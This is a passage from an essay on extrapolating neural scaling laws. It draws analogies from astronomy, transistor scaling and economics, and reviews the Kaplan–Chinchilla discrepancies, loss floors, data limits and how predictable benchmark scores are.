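The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, since experiments can also reveal conditions. Two episodes from the history of science and engineering show why people still find it persuasive.

### A rule for the planets

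In the 1760s and 1770s the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode published a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. In astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance), the rule is:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

Here n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, and so on. Mercury is a special case, where one drops the second term.

| Body | Rule | Measured |
|---|---|---|
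| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Titius and Bode had six planets to fit. When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, its distance from the Sun was within about 2% of the rule's next value. The rule also gave a value of 2.8 AU, where no planet was known, and in 1800 a group of astronomers organised a search for one. Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres at that distance on 1 January 1801, before he had heard of their plan. The rule later failed for Neptune, which it put 29% too far out, although an astronomer judging it by its two successes outside the original data would have had good reason to expect a third. Nothing in the formula distinguishes n = 7, the value for Neptune,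 from the values that worked.

Astronomers used a theory to find Neptune. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted, and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. Johann Galle looked there from Berlin and found it the same night. Le Verrier had started from the wrong distance, roughly the one the Titius–Bode rule suggested, but Newton's theory still gave him close to the right direction.

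The Titius–Bode rule had much less evidence behind it than scaling does, with eight bodies over a fiftyfold range of distance compared with hundreds of models over many orders of magnitude. The case shows only that confirming a rule's advance predictions doesn't establish how far the rule extends.

### Transistors and a limit known in advance

Chip makers also had a rule, but theirs came with a physical explanation. The rule comes from *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974). If an engineer divides every length and voltage in a transistor by the same factor κ, the electric fields inside it stay the same. The smaller transistor switches κ times as fast and uses 1/κ² of the power. Since κ² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip gives off no more heat. In an example from *MOSFET Scaling* (Critchlow, 1999),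 a fivefold shrink puts 25 times as many circuits on the same chip, running five times as fast, for the same total power.

The rule requires every voltage to shrink, including the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on. Some current still leaks through below the threshold, and how steeply it falls as the voltage drops depends on temperature, which doesn't shrink with the transistor. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues estimate in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that cutting leakage by a factor of 100 takes about 160 millivolts of extra threshold, or 80 for each factor of ten. At that rate, halving a threshold of 400 millivolts would multiply the leakage by about 300. Designers therefore have to stop lowering the threshold at some point, and then either stop lowering the supply voltage too or accept slower circuits. If the voltage stays fixed, halving every length would, in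 the ideal case, multiply the heat per unit area by eight.

Engineers knew about this limit early. Critchlow, Dennard's manager at IBM, recalls that Dennard and Gaensslen derived both the theory and its limitations in a few days around 1970. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum comment that traces the history through industry documents, quotes the 1974 paper's statement that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2005 that supply voltage had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation of chips, which went on sale around 2001. The published warning therefore came more than 25 years before the slowdown.

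The date was harder to predict than the mechanism. In *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power*, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi (1995) set out guidelines for the next ten years. According to the forum comment, they expected leakage to remain fairly unproblematic until 2004, which was at most a few years too optimistic. In its 1999 roadmap, the industry warned that problems with no known solution could block further shrinking by 2005, and two years later it changed the date to 2003. Shrinking continued, helped by new insulating materials, but clock speeds levelled off. In a later roadmap, also quoted in *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, the industry cut its long-range forecast for clock speed growth to about 8% a year, giving as one reason the slowdown that had already begun.

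Even a calculated limit depends on its assumptions. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* puts the shortest workable channel for one standard transistor design at about 100 nanometres, on assumptions that include an insulating layer 3 nanometres thick. Within a decade manufacturers were selling chips with thinner insulators and channels about half as long. The figure was a poor forecast of what companies would build, but its assumptions were stated, so engineers could see which ones to change.

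The physics was also useful after the trend broke. Dennard, Cai and Kumar updated the scaling rules to project the effects of further shrinking at a constant supply voltage. Someone who had only a graph of falling voltages would have had to wait for new data.

### Other curves through the same points

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its most general form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits both the claim that all emeralds are green and the claim that all emeralds are grue. But emeralds first examined after that date will be green if the first claim is true and blue if the second is.

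The same argument applies to scaling. Any finite set of training runs is consistent with one law that continues past the largest run and countless others that bend just beyond it. All of these laws fit the runs equally well, so any reason to expect the trend to continue must come from something other than the runs.

In this form, the argument applies to theories as much as to curves, because every observation of gravity also fits a law under which gravity reverses next year. Goodman answered that we should project the terms that people have successfully projected before, such as "green". That answer doesn't require an explanation, and it is fairly favorable to power laws.

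His puzzle is more troubling when both descriptions are natural. In the Chinchilla formula, D is the number of training tokens, which could include repeated text or leave it out. The two counts are equal for a developer who never uses the same text twice, so both versions of the formula fit every past run. Once the developer runs out of new text and starts repeating old text, the forecast data penalty keeps falling if D includes the repeats and stays the same if it doesn't. Someone who understood why more text lowers the loss would have a reason to choose one version over the other.

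### When the conditions change

James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that we can predict what will happen to Y if we change X without a full theory. In his view, we need a relation between X and Y that still holds when someone changes X from outside, without affecting Y by another route. He calls such a change an intervention, and a relation that holds under it invariant. A relation may be invariant only within a certain range. A spring, for example, stretches in proportion to the weight hung on it, but only until the weight is heavy enough to deform it permanently.

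Applied to scaling, the argument treats a forecast for a larger model as a prediction about an intervention on scale, which is reliable only if the curve still holds under that intervention. Past runs show only that the curve held for the interventions researchers have already made, so they don't show whether it will hold for the next one.

A defender of the curves can accept both premises and still mostly trust them. Researchers have deliberately raised scale many times and the relation has held, which is the kind of evidence Woodward wants. He doesn't require anyone to know why a relation is invariant. One can find a spring's safe range by hanging weights on it, without knowing anything about atoms. The main difficulty is that a much bigger run rarely changes scale alone. It may also need new sources of text or a different way of spreading the work across machines, and a successful test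 of scale is little evidence that the relation will survive those changes.

Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. In the United States, unemployment fell from 6.7% to 3.5% between 1961 and 1969, while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%, which suggested that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But in 1975 both were high, with unemployment at 8.5% and inflation at 9.1%. Robert Lucas explained the general problem in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique. The constants in a fitted economic relation depend on how people behave, and people behave differently when they expect a different policy. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages, and the trade-off disappears. A relation fitted under the old policy therefore can't be trusted to predict the effects of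 a new one.

The critique applies to the people who train neural networks, though not to the training process itself, because a network has no expectations about scaling laws. A curve of the best loss at each compute budget partly reflects developers' choices about model size, data and tuning, and they revise those choices when they read about new scaling laws. After Hoffmann and colleagues persuaded many developers to train smaller models on more text, a curve fitted to earlier practice was out of date.

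The reply is that a government can't hold the public's expectations fixed, but a developer can keep its own methods the same for its next training run. The critique therefore applies more strongly to forecasts of the whole industry five years ahead than to forecasts of the training loss of one company's next model.

### The programme for a theory of deep learning

In an April 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues call for deep learning to have the kind of theory that transistors had, which they name learning mechanics. They want it to start from first principles, be mathematical, and make predictions that simple experiments can check. It should cover the training process, a network's internal representations and its final weights together, while remaining intuitive and useful to engineers. Finally, they want it to be humble, meaning explicit about what it can't describe, just as physicists teach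 a theory's limits along with the theory. This last requirement matters most for extrapolation, because a forecaster could compare a planned run with those limits before paying for it.

Researchers have good reason to think a theory of why scaling works is possible, because they know the exact rule by which training changes a network's parameters and can record every parameter at every step. Few sciences have that kind of access. Developing the theory is difficult because billions of parameters influence each other and the structure of real data is hard to describe.

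One of their examples is an explained regularity in deep learning. Training moves the parameters downhill on the loss in steps whose size depends on the learning rate, η. In a valley with curvature s, a parameter at distance x from the bottom moves in one step to (1 − ηs)x. If s is greater than 2/η, each step takes it to the other side of the valley and further from the bottom. When researchers train a network on the whole dataset at every step, its sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays near it. They can largely explain why it stops there: the growing swings push the parameters towards flatter regions. They can't yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks. Still, the value 2/η comes from a calculation with no constant to adjust, and there is no comparable calculation of scaling exponents in realistic settings.

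Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with Kepler's, Boyle's, Snell's, Hooke's and Ohm's laws, among others, and mean the comparison to be encouraging. But these precedents, too, are all successes. The list omits the Titius–Bode rule, which would have looked like a reasonable candidate in 1810. The comparison gives some hope that a genuine law will be explained, but it doesn't help anyone decide how far an unexplained law extends.

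Forecasting is only part of why they want a theory. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, which went on to explain much more than engines, and they hope that the principles behind artificial networks will similarly help us understand brains. They also argue that it is difficult to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. Developers would benefit from less trial and error, and to some extent they already do. By studying how networks behave as their width goes to infinity, theorists found a way to set them up so that the best learning rate for a narrow network stays close to the best for a wide one. This lets developers tune a small model and transfer the settings to an expensive one. (The theory doesn't yet fully account for how well this works at practical sizes.)

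### Replies to the case for explanation

Theories also fail outside their range, sometimes without warning. After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier turned to Mercury, whose orbit was rotating slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. He proposed another unseen planet, later named Vulcan, and astronomers searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with general relativity, a new theory of gravity. Although Newton's theory had an excellent record and a full mathematical structure, nobody could have deduced from it that it would fall short near the Sun. An explanation can show where a rule will stop holding, as the physics of leakage did for Dennard's rule, without showing where the explanation itself will fail.

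Experimenters can also find some limits without any theory. For example, they can learn what happens when text runs out by deliberately giving small models too little of it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, and that further repetition helped less and less. Such experiments settle much of the puzzle about tokens and distinct tokens at a small fraction of the cost of a frontier run. But they work only when someone already suspects the condition and can reproduce it cheaply. Small experiments won't reveal a problem that occurs only in very large models.

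The most serious reply is that a wrong theory can be worse than none. Classical learning theory gave guarantees for simple models, and many researchers took it as a warning that a network with more parameters than training examples would memorise instead of learning. As Simon and colleagues point out, real networks generalise better than that theory can guarantee or explain. They also describe a newer simplification that treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters. This makes the mathematics of training solvable, but it often overstates how much data a real network needs. A developer who relied on either theory might have cancelled a run that would have succeeded, while a rival who extrapolated the curve went ahead. A new theory of scaling should therefore have to predict a change of slope that extrapolation misses before anyone relies on it for a large run.

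## How well loss can be predicted ten times further

Forecasting from scaling curves alone is most likely to work for pre-training loss, when a run uses ten times the compute and otherwise repeats what worked before. If it fails there, there is no reason to trust it for anything harder. One well-known forecast succeeded over a much larger increase in compute, while another failed and misled developers for two years.

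### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the successful prediction of GPT-4's loss in more detail than Bowman's summary does. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the researchers forecast its final loss without using any partial results from the run. They fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, none of which had used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They measured loss on the company's own code, which they had kept out of the training data, and the finished model's loss fell on the fitted curve.

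The evidence is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI shows the match on a graph and describes the accuracy as high, but does not state the size of the error. It also withholds the model's size, compute and data, so outsiders cannot repeat the forecast. OpenAI had also devoted a large part of the GPT-4 project to training methods that behave predictably at every scale, because a run that large is too expensive to tune by trial and error. The forecast therefore tested the curve under conditions that OpenAI was deliberately holding fixed.

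### The wrong advice about model size

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows with training compute C as C^0.73, and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. A developer with a thousand times the compute should then use about 155 times the parameters but 6.5 times the tokens. Developers followed this advice. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow as about C^0.5, or 32 times each for a thousandfold increase in compute. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher, which settled the question in practice.

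Loss kept falling as models grew, in line with the curves. The mistake was in how to divide the compute. Choosing that division means comparing curves, so a small error in the slope of one is enough to make the answer wrong.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the tilt to how Kaplan's group had handled the learning rate, or step size, which normally starts high and falls towards the end of a run. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, when the rate was still high, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of the earlier models were very small.

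Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They copied the 2020 set-up as closely as they could, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then corrected one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best model size changed like this:

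| Set-up | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Count the work done by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant rate | 0.50 |

(Kaplan's unadjusted exponent was 0.88. An adjustment for batch size, the amount of text a model processes at each step, brought it down to 0.73.)

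Leaving out the last layer, which turns a network's internal state into a probability for every possible token, understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The 2020 warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which for a small model could be longer than the ideal training run. The batch size was also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred steps. The schedule that Hoffmann's group had blamed made little difference, and the final set-up reproduced their result without ever lowering the learning rate.

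A straight line fit the results of both methods closely. It accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the best model size (an R² of 0.999) in the copy of the 2020 method and 99.7% in the corrected version, so a forecaster who chose between them by closeness of fit would have chosen the wrong one.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis mostly with algebra. The 2020 study had not counted the embedding parameters, which form a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table grows more slowly than the rest of the model. By their formula, it makes up half of a model with 10 million other parameters, but only about 5% of one with a billion. They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for 20 models in the 2020 size range, and left out the embedding parameters, as the 2020 study had. The exponent came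 out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the original 0.73. The true relation over that range isn't a power law, but a power law fits it well. They then trained five models with at most 5 million parameters each, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Better experiments revealed the error, and further experiments and some algebra explained it. Neither step needed a theory of why scaling works. Pearce and Song's algebra starts from a fitted formula and explains how a way of counting distorted a measurement. This weakens the claim that only an explanation can reveal the conditions under which a curve holds. But the correction took two years and the full diagnosis took four, and in the meantime several companies built very expensive models with the wrong proportions.

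### A warning inside the 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that the loss predicted by their compute law would eventually fall below the loss predicted by their data law. Loss falls with compute as C^−0.050 in the first law and with data as D^−0.095 in the second. If the best amount of data grows only as about C^0.26, then under the data law the loss can fall no faster than about C^−0.025, which is half the compute law's exponent.

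The crossing at about a trillion parameters corresponds to roughly 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. The paper's wide margin of error was justified, since its own rounded constants put the crossing nearer 100,000 petaflop-days. Ten thousand petaflop-days is 8.6 × 10²³ operations, about one and a half times what Gopher used, so within two years of the paper, training runs had reached the range where the crossing might lie.

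Kaplan's group conjectured that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats roughly the entropy of language. With hindsight, the contradiction looks more like the result of splitting compute wrongly between model size and data. If data grows as C^0.5, the data law allows the loss to fall as C^−0.048, and the two lines are nearly parallel. So the comparison gave a useful warning without any theory, but the natural interpretation of it was wrong.

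### Errors in the correction

The 2022 study also had errors. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, the third by fitting the five constants of the loss formula. *Chinchilla Scaling*, by Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph by reading each dot's position and colour, then refitted the formula.

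| Constant | 2022 fit | Replication (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E, the floor | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| α, for parameters | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β, for data | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |

Part of the trouble was that the 2022 paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from the program that searched for the best constants. It averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the total so small that the search stopped early. The program also stopped early when estimating the uncertainty, and produced a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size. A range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the group had fewer than 500.

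The faulty constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The replication's constants imply about 20, the ratio that the other two methods recommended and Chinchilla used. The practical advice didn't depend on the faulty fit, so correcting the fit didn't change it.

### What the disagreement is worth

To tell whether a wrong exponent would ruin a forecast ten times further out, we need γ, the exponent for compute. The formula for γ comes from balancing the two penalties.

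At a fixed budget, a model with 1% more parameters trains on 1% fewer tokens. That lowers the parameter penalty, A/N^α, by α% and raises the data penalty, B/D^β, by β%. At the best split the gain and the loss cancel, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio and shrink at the same rate as the budget grows. If N grows as C^a, then D grows as C^(1−a), and equal rates mean that αa = β(1 − a), or a = β/(α + β). Each penalty, and so the whole reducible loss, then falls as C^−γ, where

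γ = αa = αβ/(α + β)

The same relation can be written 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, so γ is smaller than both α and β, and the smaller of the two affects it more.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that α and β are both exactly 1/3. When they fixed both exponents at 1/3 and fitted only the other constants, the formula agreed well with the Chinchilla data and with Farseer, an independently trained family of models. The agreement with the Chinchilla data isn't surprising, since 1/3 is within two standard errors of the replication's estimates of both exponents.

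| Source | γ | Reducible loss left after 10 times the compute | After 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.155 | 70% | 24% |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.178 | 66% | 19% |
| Liu and Gore | 0.167 | 68% | 22% |

The dispute hardly matters for a single tenfold increase in compute, for which the forecasts are cuts of 30%, 34% and 32%. The gap is easier to see over four tenfold increases. With the replication's exponents, the improvement that the 2022 exponents predict from 10 times the compute takes 7.4 times, and the improvement they predict from 10,000 times takes only about 3,000 times.

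These percentages leave out the floor, which is a bigger problem for prediction than the exponent. The 2022 constants and the replication's come from largely the same runs, but with Chinchilla's budget split optimally under each formula, they give losses of 1.92 and 1.97 nats. At ten times the budget, the losses are 1.85 and 1.92, and at 10,000 times, they are 1.75 and 1.85. The replication has the steeper exponent, but its improvement from the first tenfold increase is smaller (0.05 nats against 0.07) because its higher floor leaves less loss to remove.

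The small size of these improvements also makes an accurate forecast less impressive. A forecast that ten times the compute would bring no improvement would be wrong by only 0.05 to 0.07 nats, about 3% of the total loss. A forecast within 1% of the final loss may therefore have missed a third of the improvement. A fair test compares the curve's error with the error of a forecast of no change.

### The floor and the tuning

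Many researchers have fitted curves with no floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published compute exponents. Nearly all the studies in that survey that omit the floor get about 0.05, compared with about 0.154 for reducible loss. Most of that gap comes from defining the exponent differently. When total loss is E plus a power law, its apparent exponent at any point is γ times the reducible share of the loss. In the earlier invented example, γ was 0.15 and the reducible loss was 1.00 out of 2.70, so the apparent exponent is 0.056.

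Both curves predict loss well near the data. At ten times the compute, the curve without a floor predicts 2.38 nats and the curve with one predicts 2.41. At 10,000 times, they predict 1.62 and 1.95. No model could reach 1.62, because it is below the floor of 1.70.

Including a floor doesn't help much if the data don't determine its value. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. Model size and data grew together, so the test model took about 60 times the compute of the largest fitted model. The forecast's accuracy depended on how many combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as learning rate) were tried at each size. With 4 combinations, no law was visible. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it forecast well only with 256.

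The reason is that small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A badly tuned series of small models therefore exaggerates the benefit of size, much as Kaplan's did. Lourie and colleagues found that how they counted parameters made little difference to whether a usable law emerged, which seems slightly at odds with Pearce and Song's diagnosis. But a law can be usable for forecasting loss and still give the wrong split of compute between model size and data.

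Even with tuning, their predictions were less reliable further out. They fitted the law repeatedly, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, because each sample implied a different floor. Assumptions about the floor can also change which design looks better. They compared two places to put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network at a manageable size. Within the tested range, placing them before each block of computation was better. The other arrangement eventually did better when they extrapolated with a separate floor for each design, but not when both designs shared a floor.

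Prediction error also depends on which runs a formula is fitted to. *Skaling* (2026) reports that when the Chinchilla formula was fitted to the full set of Farseer runs, its error far from those runs was about three times its error among them. When it was fitted to an L-shaped selection of the runs, its far error was four times larger again. A rival formula did much better on that selection but barely better on the full set, so some of its apparent advantage may come from being less sensitive to sparse data.

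### Breaks that lie beyond the data

All of this assumes that the curve keeps its form. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) drops that assumption and offers a formula for curves that change slope. With a single break, it is:

L = E + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the scale, in compute, data or parameters, and d is the scale at which the break occurs. Well below d, the last bracket is almost exactly 1 and the reducible loss has an exponent of c₀. Well above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The smaller the constant f is, the more abruptly the exponent changes.

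The formula shows why nobody can find a break by fitting the runs that come before it. Suppose the exponent will drop from 0.15 to 0.10. If the break is sharp (f = 0.1), the reducible loss at a tenth of the scale where the break occurs differs from the unbroken curve by less than one part in a trillion. If the break is gradual (f = 1), the difference is about half a percent. For a reducible loss of 0.2 nats, that is 0.001 nats, which is too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

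More training runs can reduce random variation, but if the curve has a sharp enough break beyond the range they cover, even an unlimited number won't make the forecast accurate. In an example from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, networks learned to add four-digit numbers, and the curve steepened at about 415 training examples. The formula extrapolated accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720.

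*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. A toy network is given strings of 40 bits, and the right answer depends only on whether an odd number of four particular bits are ones. The loss shows no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, yet a more general formula extrapolated the curve accurately. But each point on the curve was an average over more than 100 runs, which is not feasible for a frontier model.

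A hidden break does limited damage to a forecast one factor of ten ahead. If the exponent fell from 0.15 to 0.10 exactly at the largest existing run, ten times the compute would leave 79% of the reducible loss instead of 71%. On 0.2 nats, that is an error of less than 0.02. After four factors of ten it would leave 40% instead of 25%. (A run that becomes unstable and fails is another matter, and no scaling law covers it.)

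### Running out of new text

The condition most likely to change with scale is the supply of new text. If model size and training data grow in equal proportion, ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times the tokens, and 10,000 times the compute requires 100 times the tokens. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so one tenfold increase in compute from there would require about 4.4 trillion, and four would require 140 trillion.

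If a developer at Chinchilla's scale had no new text and put all the extra compute into parameters, the replication's constants imply that ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by 28%, compared with 34% if parameters and data were scaled together. Ten thousand times the compute would cut it by 49% instead of 81%, because the data penalty would not shrink. Even the 49% figure is probably optimistic. The replication left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% higher than models with similar compute, and the 10,000-fold model would have far fewer tokens per parameter than that.

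*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text for up to about four passes is nearly as good as training on new text, so repetition would stretch the supply about fourfold. Since the best amount of data grows roughly as the square root of compute, four times the tokens supports about sixteen times the compute, enough for the next tenfold increase but not much more.

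Predictions also depend on how the training text has been altered. In *Meta-Scaling Laws*, Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) trained small models on transformed data. Reversible changes, such as swapping each token for another by a fixed rule, left the exponents the same. Changes that destroyed information raised the loss floor, and no amount of extra data lowered it again. If this holds, a developer who stretches the supply of training data with summaries or heavily filtered text could keep the old slope but end up at a higher loss. The measurements need careful interpretation, though, because merging tokens also shrinks the vocabulary, which by itself lowers the measured loss.

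Liu and Gore are more optimistic about repetition. They argue that the number of training steps lowers the loss, and that new text only appears to matter because developers normally use new text at every step. If so, more passes over a large and varied enough dataset might keep the loss falling along the same curve. They present this as an implication of their theory and don't test it. The experiments on repeated text already count against the simplest version of the idea, since returns fell after about four passes. To defend it, someone would have to say in advance how varied a dataset must be for repetition to stop hurting, and show that small models trained on such a dataset stay on the curve well beyond the fourth pass.

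## Whether lower loss predicts performance on tasks

Some researchers forecast test scores in two steps, predicting loss from compute and then the score from loss. Others fit a curve directly from compute to score. Both approaches have produced accurate forecasts, but mostly on tests where small models already do better than guessing. The debate began over tests where small models score at chance.

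### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google collected tasks, such as three-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words, on which small language models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

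Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from harsh scoring. A test that demands an exact match gives a model no credit for getting three of four digits right. When they scored arithmetic by how many tokens had to be changed to correct each answer, performance improved steadily instead of jumping.

Lambert's calculation for 1,000 tokens also applies to a task with ten steps. If a model has to get every step right and its errors are independent, its score on the task is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

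| Accuracy per step | Score on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

On a task that requires ten independent steps to all be correct, raising per-step accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than 3 percentage points to the score, while the smaller increase from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49. On a test of 100 such tasks, models with per-step accuracies of 0.50 and 0.60 would both usually score 0 or 1, so someone who looked only at the scores would see no progress.

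A forecaster who measures accuracy on the individual steps can predict the jump, because anyone can calculate 0.9¹⁰ before a model reaches 0.9. The jump is still real. A company that needs all ten steps done gets little from a model that usually fails at least one of them, so a rise in the score from 11% to 60% makes the model much more useful to it.

Better scoring didn't remove every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, models stayed at chance until their pre-training loss fell below a threshold, even when the metric was continuous. The ten-step calculation also helps only with tasks that divide into scorable steps. Many of the most popular tests are multiple-choice, where a model answers in a single step, and their scores have been hard to predict too.

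### Why the wrong answers matter

To mark a multiple-choice question, researchers often calculate the probability a model gives each possible answer and count the most probable one as its choice. The score therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each of three wrong answers 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. It gets the question right because the right answer is the most probable option. A larger model gives the right answer 4% but one of the wrong answers 5%, perhaps because it has picked up a common misconception. Its loss on the right answer is 0.69 nats lower than the small model's, but it gets the question wrong.

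Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how the scoring method affects the correlation between compute and performance, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. They first scored each question by the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this score's correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, that proportion fell to 40%. It fell again when they marked each answer right or wrong.

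This complicates the 2023 reply to Wei's group, which was written by three researchers who also worked on the 2024 study. The simplest version of that reply implies that using the Brier score should restore predictability, because the score is a continuous measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. It didn't, because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A forecaster therefore needs to predict those probabilities too, and Schaeffer and colleagues think this might be possible because they also change with compute.

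These correlations are for individual questions, but a test score is an average over hundreds or thousands of them. As a model grows, its score can rise smoothly even if it gets some questions wrong that it used to get right, as long as more questions change from wrong to right. So the result explains why nobody can predict which questions a larger model will get right, but it doesn't rule out a good forecast of how many it will get right.

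### Forecasts that came close

OpenAI made the best-known early forecast of this kind, for GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with tests to check the code. According to the company's technical report, its researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and made their predictions before training finished. They extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

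They extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, rather than the share of problems solved, and found that it approached zero along a power law. Taking logarithms undoes some of the compression at the bottom of the ten-step table, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts for as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. They also dropped the hardest problems, on which small models gave too little signal to fit.

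The same report includes a trend that reversed. In a task called "hindsight neglect", a model is given the odds of a bet and how it turned out, and must decide whether the bet was worth taking. It fails if it judges by the outcome. The task came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and OpenAI's earlier models had generally got worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 got almost every question right. OpenAI doesn't report a failed forecast for this task, but extending the earlier trend would have produced a badly wrong one.

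Meta forecast the accuracy of Llama 3, released in 2024, on the ARC Challenge benchmark in two steps. Its researchers fitted one curve from compute to the loss on the right answer, and an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy. The forecast spanned about four orders of magnitude in compute and was only slightly below the score of the finished model, which has 405 billion parameters. The second step required less extrapolation than the first because it also used results from the larger models of the previous generation.

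In the same year, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues applied a similar method to OLMo, an open family of models. They based their forecasts on a "ladder" of small models that took about 1% as much compute to train as the target models. On four multiple-choice tests, their forecasts for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters were within two percentage points of the actual scores. On four other tests, the average error was about seven points.

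Results since then suggest that the intermediate step may be unnecessary. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to compute with the formula

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. On a test with four options, a raw score of 40% becomes 0.2. A and α are constants fitted separately for each test.

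The formula is smooth but can produce what looks like a jump. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, it replaces the score with its square root. A score that starts at 0.01% rises to 1%, then 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. The first tenfold increase adds one point and the third adds 22.

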